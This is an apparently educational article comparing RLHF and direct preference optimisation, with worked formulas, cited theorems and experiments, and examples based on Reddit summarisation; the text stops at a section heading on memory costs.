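# Reinforcement learning from human feedback versus direct preference optimisation: practical trade-offs and the need for explicit evaluation criteria

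## How the two methods turn comparisons into a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are two methods of training a generative model, such as a language model or an image generator, on people's choices between pairs of outputs. Developers use them for tasks where people can recognise a good result but cannot write a formula for one, such as producing a faithful summary or an attractive picture. RLHF has two stages. The first fits a separate model, the reward model, to the choices, so that it gives higher scores to the kind of output people picked. The second trains the original model by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. DPO trains the original model on the recorded choices with a single loss function, a measure of error that training reduces, and uses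 no separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

The two-stage method began with video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips a second or two long and asked which behaviour they preferred. About an hour of this was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. OpenAI then used it to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows written instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that their labellers preferred the outputs of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. DPO followed in May 2023, when many groups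 were struggling to reproduce the two-stage method in the open, as Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that one supervised loss could replace both stages.

Researchers call the model under training the *policy*. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a text is the probability that the model would write that text in response to the prompt. The policy is therefore a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. These probabilities are very small, so researchers work with their logarithms. A log-probability of −20 means about two chances in a billion. Both methods train the model by raising some of these log-probabilities and lowering others.

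### From one choice to a formula

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a twenty-year-old man is nervous about his first ever date and asks for tips. The date is tomorrow, with a girl he met at a festival a few days ago, and they will cycle to the beach. Summary A mentions the first date, the cycling and his nerves. Summary B omits all three but mentions that he met the girl a few days ago. Both mention the beach and the request for advice.

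Suppose a person reads the post, compares the summaries and picks A. The dataset then stores a preference pair, which consists of the post, summary A marked as chosen, and summary B marked as rejected. In its basic form, this record doesn't include the person's reasons or how close the decision was. Researchers settled on comparisons because people had trouble giving consistent numerical scores, as Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments. Writing an ideal answer is harder still. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people can often compare two answers on tone or politeness even when they could not specify the single correct one.

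A model must first write the two summaries to be compared, and a raw language model is poorly suited to this because it has only learned to continue text from the internet. Developers therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they take prompts paired with good answers and raise the probability of those answers, token by token. Stiennon and colleagues used the short summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts. This already produces a usable summariser, but according to them, the training does not distinguish between important and trivial departures from the example, so inventing a fact may count no more than choosing a different synonym. It also pulls the model towards the bad examples along with the good ones. One copy of the fine-tuned model then becomes the starting point for the policy, and another stays frozen as the reference model.

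To learn from the choice of A, both methods need a rule that connects choices to scores, and both normally use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each output a score r. The probability that a person chooses A over B is then

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and A has a 73% chance. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give 73% again, since only the difference enters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

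The formula rests on the fairly strong assumption that all of a person's choices depend on one score per output, plus noise that matters less as the gap between scores widens. Christiano and colleagues modified the last part by adding a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when the better option is obvious.

### RLHF: fit a reward model, then train against it

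The reward model usually begins as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. Developers take off the last layer, which outputs token probabilities, and attach one that outputs a single number. The post and summary A go in, and r(A) comes out; the same happens for B. The loss for the pair is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

which is small when the scores give the person's actual choice a high probability. With 2 for A and 1 for B the loss is 0.31. With the scores the wrong way round it is 1.31. Training repeats this over the whole dataset (the one that Stiennon and colleagues released has 64,832 comparisons) and adjusts the model's weights to bring the average down.

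For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues collected more comparisons from each labeller by asking for a ranking of between four and nine outputs per prompt. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted, fitting those examples at the expense of new ones. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together solved this. In a test that split the labellers into groups, the reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training data 72% of the time and those of the remaining labellers 70% of the time. Two labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the models had little room to improve.

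The reinforcement learning stage needs prompts but no further human choices. Take a different Reddit post. The policy writes a summary of it and the reward model scores the summary, say at 2. The training program then subtracts a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the reference model:

reward = r(output) − β × (log π(output) − log π_ref(output))

Here π(output) is the output's probability under the policy, π_ref(output) is its probability under the reference model, and β (beta) is a weight that the developers set. Suppose β is 0.1 and the summary's log-probability is −19 under the policy and −20 under the reference model. The penalty is then 0.1 and the reward is 1.9. If the policy drifts until the figures are −10 and −20, the penalty is 1, which removes half the score. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of this difference in log-probabilities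 over the policy's outputs.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing to a single kind of output, and it keeps the summaries close to those the reward model saw in training. Beyond that range, a high score may not indicate a good summary, and scores can rise while quality falls, a failure known as over-optimisation. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep text coherent and on topic in their story-continuation tasks, where labellers judged only style. Part of the standard for good writing therefore came from β and the reference model rather than from the labellers' judgements.

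The last step is to update the policy using the reward. Christiano and colleagues had used other algorithms for this, but from Ziegler and colleagues onwards the classic choice for language models was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A reward of 1.9 is hard to use on its own, because it might be excellent for a summary of a rambling post but mediocre for an easy one. It also arrives only when the summary is complete, so it doesn't show which words raised or lowered it. PPO therefore adds a value model, which predicts at each token what reward the finished output will get. Subtracting this prediction from the actual reward gives the *advantage*. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

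PPO also clips its updates. Once a token's probability has moved a set proportion from its old value in the favoured direction, moving it further brings no additional gain. Developers can then make several updates from one batch of outputs without the policy changing drastically. The updated policy then writes new summaries and the loop starts again. Ziegler and colleagues used two million outputs in this loop. Ouyang and colleagues found that the loop made their model worse at some standard language benchmarks, and they largely reversed the losses by mixing in updates on ordinary pretraining text.

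In the *Reinforcement Learning* chapter of his textbook, Lambert counts four models in this set-up. The policy generates the outputs, the reward model scores them, the reference model provides the baseline for the penalty, and the value model estimates the expected result, which PPO compares with the actual one. Only the policy and the value model change during this stage. All four are typically large language models, which accounts for much of the method's cost.

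The original choice of A over B affected the policy only indirectly. It shifted the reward model a little, and the reward model then scored many summaries that no person ever read. A modest number of human choices can therefore guide a very long training run, but any errors in the scores influence training just as widely.

### DPO: apply the choice to the policy itself

DPO feeds the preference pair straight to the policy. Rafailov and colleagues proved that the best possible policy for RLHF's penalised reward determines the underlying score, up to a constant that every output to the same prompt shares and that therefore drops out of any comparison. So one can write the score in terms of the policy's own probabilities. This is the implicit reward:

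implicit reward = β × (log π(output) − log π_ref(output))

It is the same expression as the KL penalty, in a different role. In RLHF it is the price of making an output more likely than it was under the reference model. In DPO it serves as the output's score. Putting it into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of r gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β × [log π(chosen) − log π_ref(chosen)] − β × [log π(rejected) − log π_ref(rejected)] )

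At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero. The formula gives A a 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.693. Now suppose β is 0.1 and training has changed the log-probabilities as follows.

| Summary | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, policy | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | −20 | −19 | +1 | 0.1 |
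| B (rejected) | −22 | −25 | −3 | −0.3 |

The margin between the implicit rewards is 0.4, so the formula now gives A a 60% chance of being preferred, and the loss has fallen to 0.513. A was already the more likely summary before training, with a log-probability of −20 against −22, but this doesn't affect the loss, which depends only on how much the log-probabilities have changed from the reference model's.

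The size of each update depends on how badly the policy orders the pair. The weight is σ(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen), which is 0.5 at the start and 0.40 once the chosen response leads by a margin of 0.4. It would be 0.60 if the rejected response led by the same margin. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weighting, the language model could degenerate. β also works a little differently in DPO than in RLHF, since there is no penalty to monitor during training. With β at 0.1, a margin of 0.4 takes a combined shift of 4 in the log-probabilities; with β at 0.5, it takes only 0.8. A larger β therefore produces the same margin with a smaller shift, which leaves the policy closer to where it began.

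The loss does not require the chosen summary to become more probable. If A had fallen from −20 to −21 and B from −22 to −27, the margin would still be 0.4 and the loss 0.513. Lambert gives an example from a training run of Olmo, a small open language model, in which the margin widens while the probability of the chosen outputs declines.

Developers sample pairs of outputs from the reference model, collect people's choices between them, and minimise the loss, which takes about four lines of code. Often they would rather reuse a public dataset whose outputs came from a different model. Rafailov and colleagues did this with 170,000 assistant dialogues from the AI company Anthropic. They first fine-tuned an available model on the chosen responses alone, so that the reference model would at least resemble the source of the data.

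### Two distinctions that people run together

In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, another chapter of the textbook, Lambert argues that DPO does learn a reward model, which is the policy itself rather than a separate model. People often describe DPO as the method without a reward model, which Lambert says misses the point of the derivation.

Whether to train offline or online is a separate choice. Offline training uses a fixed set of outputs, while online training uses outputs that the policy has just generated, so the training data changes as the policy does. In their classic forms, the two methods differ in both respects, because PPO has a separate reward model and trains online, while DPO has none and trains offline. A direct comparison therefore changes two things at once, and either could explain why one method performs better.

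*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, compared training with the DPO loss at several settings from offline to fully online. One copy of the model generates outputs while another learns, and the settings differ in how often the generating copy receives the latest weights. Training is fully online if that copy is updated after every training step and offline if it is never updated. The researchers also tried updating it every 5, 10 and 100 steps. For open-ended requests, an existing reward model scored several outputs to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs became the chosen and rejected responses in a pair, so DPO relied on a separate reward model whether training was offline or online.

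| | Offline: fixed outputs | Online: fresh outputs from the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | DPO on stored outputs that a reward model has ranked | RLHF with PPO; DPO on fresh outputs that a reward model has ranked |
| No separate reward model | DPO on stored human choices | DPO on fresh outputs that a model judge, an automatic check or the policy's own implicit reward has compared |

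The argument for fresh outputs is that stored ones become less relevant as the model changes. *SAIL* (2026), which deals with image generators, describes a growing gap between what the model currently produces and the fixed preference data. In the Reddit example, a policy that has trained for a while may no longer write anything like summary A or summary B, so the stored preference between them would have little bearing on its current mistakes.

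New outputs, however, have no preference labels, so online DPO needs a way to judge them during training. Having people do this at every step is too expensive. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes online AI feedback, in which the policy generates two responses, a language model prompted to act as judge picks one, and the pair goes into the DPO loss. Other methods use the policy's own implicit reward to choose between responses, which *SAIL* describes as attractive for images because preference data is harder to collect there than for text. This removes the need for a separate judge but adds no new human preferences. Either way, online DPO loses much of DPO's original simplicity because the training loop must again generate text and usually includes a second model.

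The older papers use "online" in another sense, to mean gathering new *human* choices during training. Ziegler and colleagues kept sending the policy's latest outputs to labellers and retrained the reward model 19 times. For Reddit summaries, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's outputs. For simple style tasks, collecting new choices during training made no real difference. Stiennon and colleagues call their data collection offline because they sent comparisons to labellers in large batches, but their PPO stage generated new summaries throughout and so was online in the current sense.

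### GRPO and verifiable rewards

By 2025 much online training had moved from PPO to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which was introduced in 2024 and does not use a value model. The policy generates several outputs for the same prompt, and the average of their scores replaces the value model's prediction. If four outputs score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the first has an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25 each.

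Scores of 1 and 0 are typical of a verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check, such as a unit test for code or a known answer to a maths problem, so no one has to judge quality. Lanchantin and colleagues used a checker that accepts 1/2, 2/4 and 0.5 as the same answer. They left out multiple-choice questions, where a policy can score by guessing, and proofs, which answer-matching cannot easily check. The same check can supply DPO with pairs by using a correct answer as the chosen output and an incorrect one as the rejected output. If the answers to a problem are all right or all wrong, DPO has no pair to train on and GRPO's advantages are all zero, so the policy learns nothing from that problem under either method. GRPO also works with a reward model's scores. There is no answer key for the man and his beach date, and a program could check the length of a summary but could hardly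 determine whether it is the better one.

### What both methods take as given

The reward-model loss and the DPO loss take the same input, a post and two summaries with one marked as chosen. Neither loss includes the reason for the choice. If the person had preferred B because it explains how the two of them met, the same formulas would have trained the model to favour B instead.

Someone has to decide beforehand what "better" means. Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries that were as good as possible by their own judgement, which came down to how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who cannot read it, and they trained their hired labellers to agree with them. Longer summaries cover more but take longer to read, and the researchers call the choice of balance between the two arbitrary. Yet differences in length explained about a third of the lead that their larger human-feedback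 model had over its supervised counterpart. Defining "better" is also difficult for images, since a single reward model, according to *SAIL*, often fails to capture qualities as different as composition and realism.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT follows the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, rather than human values in general. They also had to decide what labellers should prioritise when criteria conflicted, as when a user asks for something potentially harmful. They put helpfulness to the user first while collecting training data, but asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A policy trained on the first set of choices, by RLHF or by DPO, would then be judged by a different standard.

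## What the mathematics proves about when the two methods agree

Under certain assumptions, RLHF and DPO produce the same policy when trained on the same preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues obtained the DPO loss by deriving the optimal policy for RLHF's reinforcement learning stage mathematically. Later proofs show which method performs better when the assumptions fail, as they do to some degree in any real network.

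### From the penalised reward to the DPO loss

Take a single prompt, and let r(y) be the score of an output y. RLHF's second stage looks for the policy π with the highest average score after the KL penalty:

Σ π(y) × [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

The sign Σ means a sum over every possible output. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the score can move inside the logarithm, and the expression becomes

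−β × Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ] )

The terms in square brackets are the reference model's probabilities, reweighted in favour of high scores. They don't add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Their sum is

Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

which statisticians call the partition function. Dividing each term by Z gives a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of π*, the quantity that RLHF maximises is

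β log Z − β KL(π, π*)

The policy has no influence on Z, which depends only on the reference model, the scores and β. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π* itself. Taking logarithms in the formula for π* and solving for the score gives

r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores:

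r(A) − r(B) = β log( π*(A) / π_ref(A) ) + β log Z − β log( π*(B) / π_ref(B) ) − β log Z

The two β log Z terms cancel, leaving the difference between the implicit rewards. Replacing π* with the trainable policy and taking the negative log-probability of the recorded choice gives the DPO loss.

Without this cancellation, the method would be useless for text because it would have to compute Z, a sum over every possible output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^141 possible thirty-token summaries.

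Suppose there are only three outputs, which score 2, 1 and 0. If the reference model gives each a probability of one third and β is 1, Z is 3.70.

| Output | Score | Probability under the best policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 2 | 0.665 | 0.69 |
| Middle | 1 | 0.245 | −0.31 |
| Worst | 0 | 0.090 | −1.31 |

Every implicit reward is lower than the score by 1.31, which is log Z, so the gaps between outputs are unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues proved that losing this constant does no harm, because adding the same amount to every score for a prompt does not change the best policy.

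They concluded from this that DPO loses no generality, because for any score that fits the Bradley-Terry formula, some policy has an implicit reward with the same gaps. But that policy may be any distribution over outputs. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) points out that this treats a language model as a table with a separate adjustable entry for each output to each prompt. A real network has far fewer weights than such a table has entries, so changing one probability also changes others.

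### Conditions for a tie

A network's *policy class* is the set of distributions it can produce with different weights, and a reward model's *reward class* is the set of scoring functions it can produce. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO can agree even without the enormous table, as long as these two classes match.

RLHF and DPO produce the same policy when the reward class contains exactly those scores that are the log-probabilities of some policy in the policy class. Both methods fit the Bradley-Terry formula to the same preference pairs over the same set of scores, so they find the same best-fitting score. DPO needs no further step, because that score is already the log-probabilities of a policy. RLHF then searches for the policy that maximises the score, and finds that same policy. This holds for any set of preference pairs,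 however small or unrepresentative.

The first theorem leaves out the reference model and replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for keeping probabilities spread out. It also requires every stage of training to reach its exact optimum. The second theorem restores the reference model but adds the requirement that the policy class contain the policy that best fits the pairs out of all possible policies.

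Developers usually start the reward model as a copy of the language model, but this does not guarantee that the classes match. The reward model assigns one number to a finished output, whereas an implicit reward must be a sum of per-token terms, each derived from a probability distribution over the next token.

Swamy and colleagues observe that two-stage online training has generally beaten offline training in academic, industrial and open-source comparisons, even though information theory makes RLHF's extra stage look wasteful. Developers compute the reward model from the preference pairs, so by the *data processing inequality* it cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs do, and it may contain less. The outputs that the policy generates during reinforcement learning add no information about those preferences either, since no person has judged them.

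Swamy and colleagues explain this by a *generation–verification gap*. For many problems, such as sudoku, checking an answer is easier than producing one. If the same is true of summaries, a modest number of comparisons may be enough to learn a fairly simple reward model. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are optimal for some simple reward model, whereas DPO searches the whole policy class. Information is still lost, but the smaller search more than makes up for it. Their summarisation experiments did not prove this explanation, but found less evidence against it than against the several others they tested.

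### When a network cannot represent the answer

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that the networks are adequate. They assume that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula applied to a true score, that comparisons are unlimited, and that training reaches its exact optimum. They judge each policy by its average true score minus the KL penalty.

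| | Reward class contains the true score | Reward class too weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the best policy** | Tie, and both are optimal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy class too weak** | RLHF at least as good | Depends on the case |

The two cases where one method can do better than the other follow almost directly from the set-up. If the reward model can learn the true score exactly, RLHF's second stage maximises the same quantity that Shi and colleagues use to judge the result, so no other policy in the class can beat it. If the policy class contains the best policy, DPO finds it from unlimited comparisons, and RLHF with a flawed reward model can at best match it.

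Shi and colleagues constructed examples with three outputs, two good ones that score 1 and a bad one that scores 0, to show that the gaps can be real. The reference model gives each output a probability of one third. The weak policy effectively has one adjustable number, s, and gives the two good outputs and the bad one probabilities proportional to e^s, e^−s and 1, respectively. Raising one good output above the bad one therefore pushes the other good output below it. DPO's loss counts every pairwise preference, so the two effects cancel. The optimum is s = 0, which leaves the policy identical to the reference model. RLHF maximises an average, so it can give up one of the good outputs. With β at 0.1 and s at 3, the probabilities are 0.95, 0.002 and 0.05, and the penalised reward is 0.86, against 0.67 for the reference model. RLHF therefore does better on the objective that both methods share,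 but its policy almost never produces the second good output, which scores as high as the first.

Shi and colleagues proved that DPO can stay stuck at the same policy even when it trains on fresh outputs (online DPO) with a sampling scheme designed to bring its objective close to RLHF's.

If the restriction applies to the reward model instead, so that the bad output's score always lies halfway between those of the two good ones, the best fit gives all three the same score. Reinforcement learning on a constant score returns the reference model, while DPO with an unrestricted policy cuts the bad output's probability to about 0.00002.

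When the reward model class and the policy class are both too limited, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well if the two classes match, and online DPO can outperform both. If the classes don't match, either RLHF or DPO may do better. In one constructed example, RLHF does better even though its reward model ranks a good output below the bad one. The reward model can produce only one fixed set of scores, which gives two equally good outputs 0.1 and −0.1 and the bad one 0. These mistaken scores happen to make the policy favour one of the good outputs, so RLHF achieves a penalised reward of about 0.73, against 0.67 for DPO. DPO's implicit reward nevertheless fits the comparisons better.

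Gopalan and colleagues use the same family of policies to show that DPO can do worse than no training. An estimator is *misspecified* if the true answer lies outside the set of answers it can give. When DPO is misspecified, it settles on the implicit reward that best matches the true preference probabilities, weighting each pair of outputs by how often people compared it. The result therefore depends on which comparisons people collected.

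In the earlier example, three outputs score 2, 1 and 0, with equal reference probabilities and an average score of 1. Suppose the policy's probabilities are proportional to e^−s for the best output, e^s for the middle and 1 for the worst, and β is 10. If nearly all the comparisons are between the middle and worst outputs, DPO raises the middle one's probability to fit them, which lowers the best one's because both depend on s. The probabilities become 0.30 for the best, 0.37 for the middle and 0.33 for the worst, and the average score drops to 0.97. If nearly all the comparisons are between the best and middle outputs, s becomes negative and the average rises to 1.02. RLHF with an accurate reward model also reaches about 1.02, whichever pairs people compared most.

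In Gopalan and colleagues' example, DPO fails even though the comparisons are unlimited and follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and the reference model gives every output a reasonable probability. An earlier result concerns *coverage*, meaning how well the data represents the outputs a policy might produce. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) summarise it in their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*: offline methods such as DPO need data that covers every policy they might consider, whereas online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of the best policy. Gopalan and colleagues' example has full coverage, so the mix of comparisons also matters. For summaries, this would mean that a dataset full of comparisons between mediocre and poor outputs could make the best ones less likely, if the policy is too limited to raise the probability of some outputs without lowering that of others.

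Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number for each output in the training pairs. These numbers absorb the part of the true score that the policy cannot express, and a penalty restricts them to adjustments that would not change RLHF's solution. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on general preference data and then tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. When they trained on questions from MMLU-Pro itself, accuracy was 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. The correction helps, but they did not include RLHF in the comparison, so the results don't show whether AuxDPO performs as well as RLHF.

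Shi and colleagues checked their own four cases with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019. They used an existing model that scores harmlessness as the true scorer. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when it had the true scorer and the policy was weak. DPO did better when the reward model was weak and the policy was fully trainable, and also when both were weakened. The researchers attribute the last result to their reward model being weaker than the policy.

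These results fit the theory, but the experiments are small and depart from ordinary practice. The researchers used a more stable method instead of PPO, which adjusts the policy until the gap between two outputs' implicit rewards matches the gap between their scores. Online DPO also received exact preference probabilities from the true scorer, while the weak reward model learned from a stored dataset. Online DPO's advantage over the weak reward model may therefore come partly from better labels.

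### When comparisons are scarce

Even when the reward model and the policy can each represent the right answer, they may need different amounts of data to learn it. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that a language model generates text one token at a time. A reward model only has to score a finished text, but the best policy has to set the probability of each token according to the scores of all the texts that might follow it, weighted by how likely the reference model is to produce them. The policy's target therefore depends on both people's preferences and the reference model's probabilities, and it can be complicated even when the preferences are simple.

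They prove this for an artificial task in which the output is just two tokens long. Each token has d numerical features, and only k of the first token's features affect the score. A reward model can exploit this by looking for a few features that explain the comparisons. In DPO, the first token's target also includes the expected value of the second token, which may depend on all d features. With n comparisons, the error in the score differences is of order

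k log d / n for reward learning, and d / n for DPO.

With d = 1,000 and k = 10, k log d is about 69. Ignoring constants, DPO's error is 1,000/n and reward learning's is 69/n, so DPO would need over fourteen times as many comparisons to be equally accurate.

The advantage is larger when fewer features matter. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Yao, He and Gastpar in which an effective reward model used between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features. With 1,000 features, k would be between 42 and 75, and DPO would need only two to three and a half times as much data.

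A bigger difficulty is that, to reach k log d / n, the reward model must find the best fit that uses no more than k features, which is generally impractical to compute. Shi and colleagues also analyse a practical alternative that penalises large weights, but its guaranteed error is the square root of k log d / n. In the example, this is larger than DPO's d / n once there are more than about 14,500 comparisons. The proof that DPO cannot do better than d / n requires n to be of order d², which is a million in the example, so the practical estimator has a weaker guarantee than DPO where that proof applies. The result establishes a gap for an ideal learner on a two-token task, and Shi and colleagues say that their theorems do not directly extend to three or more tokens. The gap disappears if the score and the policy depend on features of the whole output rather than of each token.

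Their experiment on real text is consistent with the theorem. They trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, either as a reward model or with DPO, and tested how well it had learned people's judgements of which response was better and which was safer. As the number of comparisons fell, the reward model learned both kinds of judgement better than DPO did. How well implicit rewards score unfamiliar outputs is a separate question that needs its own experiments.

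### Outputs that appear in no pair

A preference pair covers only two of the vast number of outputs a policy can produce. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that this limited coverage is a weakness of DPO in particular. Their theorem states that every policy RLHF can reach from a given dataset also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss cannot be reached by RLHF. If so, DPO can produce any RLHF solution that exploits errors in the reward model, as well as others that RLHF cannot.

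They prove the second half with a counterexample. There are three outputs and a single preference, for the first over the second.

| | First (chosen) | Second (rejected) | Third (in no pair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| RLHF's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a is the policy's probability for the first output and b its probability for the second, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). This is zero when b is zero, for any positive a, so the remaining probability can go to the third output without affecting the loss. RLHF cannot give the third output any probability if the reference policy gives it none, because RLHF's best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β).

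The contrast depends on the third output having a reference probability of exactly zero. A language model normally gives every token some probability, however small, so no text has a reference probability of zero. (If one did, its implicit reward would be undefined, as Raheja and Pochhi point out.) Suppose instead that the reference model gives the third output a probability of one in a million. With β at 0.1, RLHF's best policy makes this output nine times as likely as the first if the reward model scores it about 1.5 higher. The reward model wasn't trained on any comparison that included the third output, so its score could be wrong by that much. The counterexample therefore doesn't prove that RLHF is safe from this failure in real language models.

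It is still true that the DPO loss contains no term for the third output, so it does not penalise probability moving there. In RLHF, the policy generates the third output more often as its probability rises, and each time the reward model scores it and the KL penalty applies. The penalty is large because the output is unlikely under the reference model, so only a serious scoring error can outweigh it.

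Xu and colleagues also ran a small test in which the problem does not depend on a zero. They used eight prompts and eight possible responses, with preference pairs for only some of the combinations. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The separate reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low. The test shows that the problem can occur in a tiny trained network, but it doesn't measure how often the problem occurs in a large one.

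DPO training can also make the chosen output less likely, because the loss depends only on that output's margin over the rejected one. Suppose that training with β at 0.1 lowers the chosen output's log-probability from −20 to −22 and the rejected output's from −22 to −30. The loss drops from 0.693 to 0.437, but the chosen output becomes about seven times less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*. It may be harmless if the probability moves to outputs that are just as good. They call it catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse ones, such as answers with the opposite meaning.

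To see where the probability goes, they trained models with DPO on a single prompt, which asks whether the model agrees with a statement and takes a one-token answer. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the gain went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

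Their explanation concerns how a language model represents words. At each step, the network computes a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. Every token also has a vector, and the better it lines up with the network's, the higher the token's score and the more likely the token becomes. DPO moves the network's vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose the vectors are (3, 1) for "No", (3, −1) for "Never" and (−3, 2) for "Yes", and that "No" is chosen over "Never". The difference between those two is (0, 2), because the large component they share, which might stand for disagreement, cancels out. Adding this difference to the network's vector raises the score of "No" by 2 and that of "Yes" by 4. If training continues, "Yes" can become more likely than "No", although the data contained no preference for it.

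For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how similar the model's internal vectors are for the chosen and rejected outputs. In their experiments, it identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, while other similarity measures, including ones based on shared tokens, did not. Displacement can make a model less safe. When they used preference training to teach Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the most similar outputs prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a loss term that directly raises the probability of the chosen output.

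This may be a problem for subjective tasks such as summarisation, where two competent summaries of the same post are likely to be similar and a developer may want the policy to learn a careful judgement between them. RLHF offers some protection, because a policy that began to answer "Yes" would soon generate that answer and the reward model could give it a low score, but how well this works depends on how the reward model scores "Yes".

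### From ideal optima to trained networks

All the theorems that rank the two methods assume that a true score exists. This may be a reasonable simplification for one person and a clear task. Swamy and colleagues concede that the Bradley-Terry formula is not a reasonable assumption when a dataset pools many raters' choices, as any large dataset must. If some raters want summaries that cover everything and others want short ones, no single score accounts for all their choices, so it is unclear what it would mean for RLHF's policy to be "at least as good" as DPO's.

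Even with a true score, a developer would not know which of Shi and colleagues' four cases applied, because no one can tell by inspecting a network whether it can represent the right reward or the right policy. Size is a rough guide at best. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters and its largest policy had 175 billion, but scoring a text may be much easier than writing one.

The theorems also describe the minimum of each loss, which training rarely reaches. This matters particularly for the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near the reference model. Raheja and Pochhi note that in DPO this constraint holds only at the optimal solution, not during training. PPO applies its penalty throughout training, but it has to estimate from samples how to improve the policy, and those estimates may be poor.

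Shi and colleagues support their theory with an early experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, in which DPO beat PPO at writing positive film reviews. They attribute the result to PPO's weak reward model. But Rafailov and colleagues also ran PPO with the true scorer in place of the reward model, and DPO still scored higher for the same drift from the reference model. According to Shi and colleagues' own theorem, this could not have happened if PPO had reached its optimum, so the shortfall must have come from the PPO training run itself.

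## Engineering measurements of what each method costs

The theorems compare the policies that perfect training would produce, without accounting for the resources that training requires. Developers need memory to hold the models, time to generate and process text, and people who can keep a training run stable. DPO needs less of all three than RLHF when its preference pairs already exist, but much of this advantage disappears when developers use DPO with newly generated outputs.

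### A memory budget

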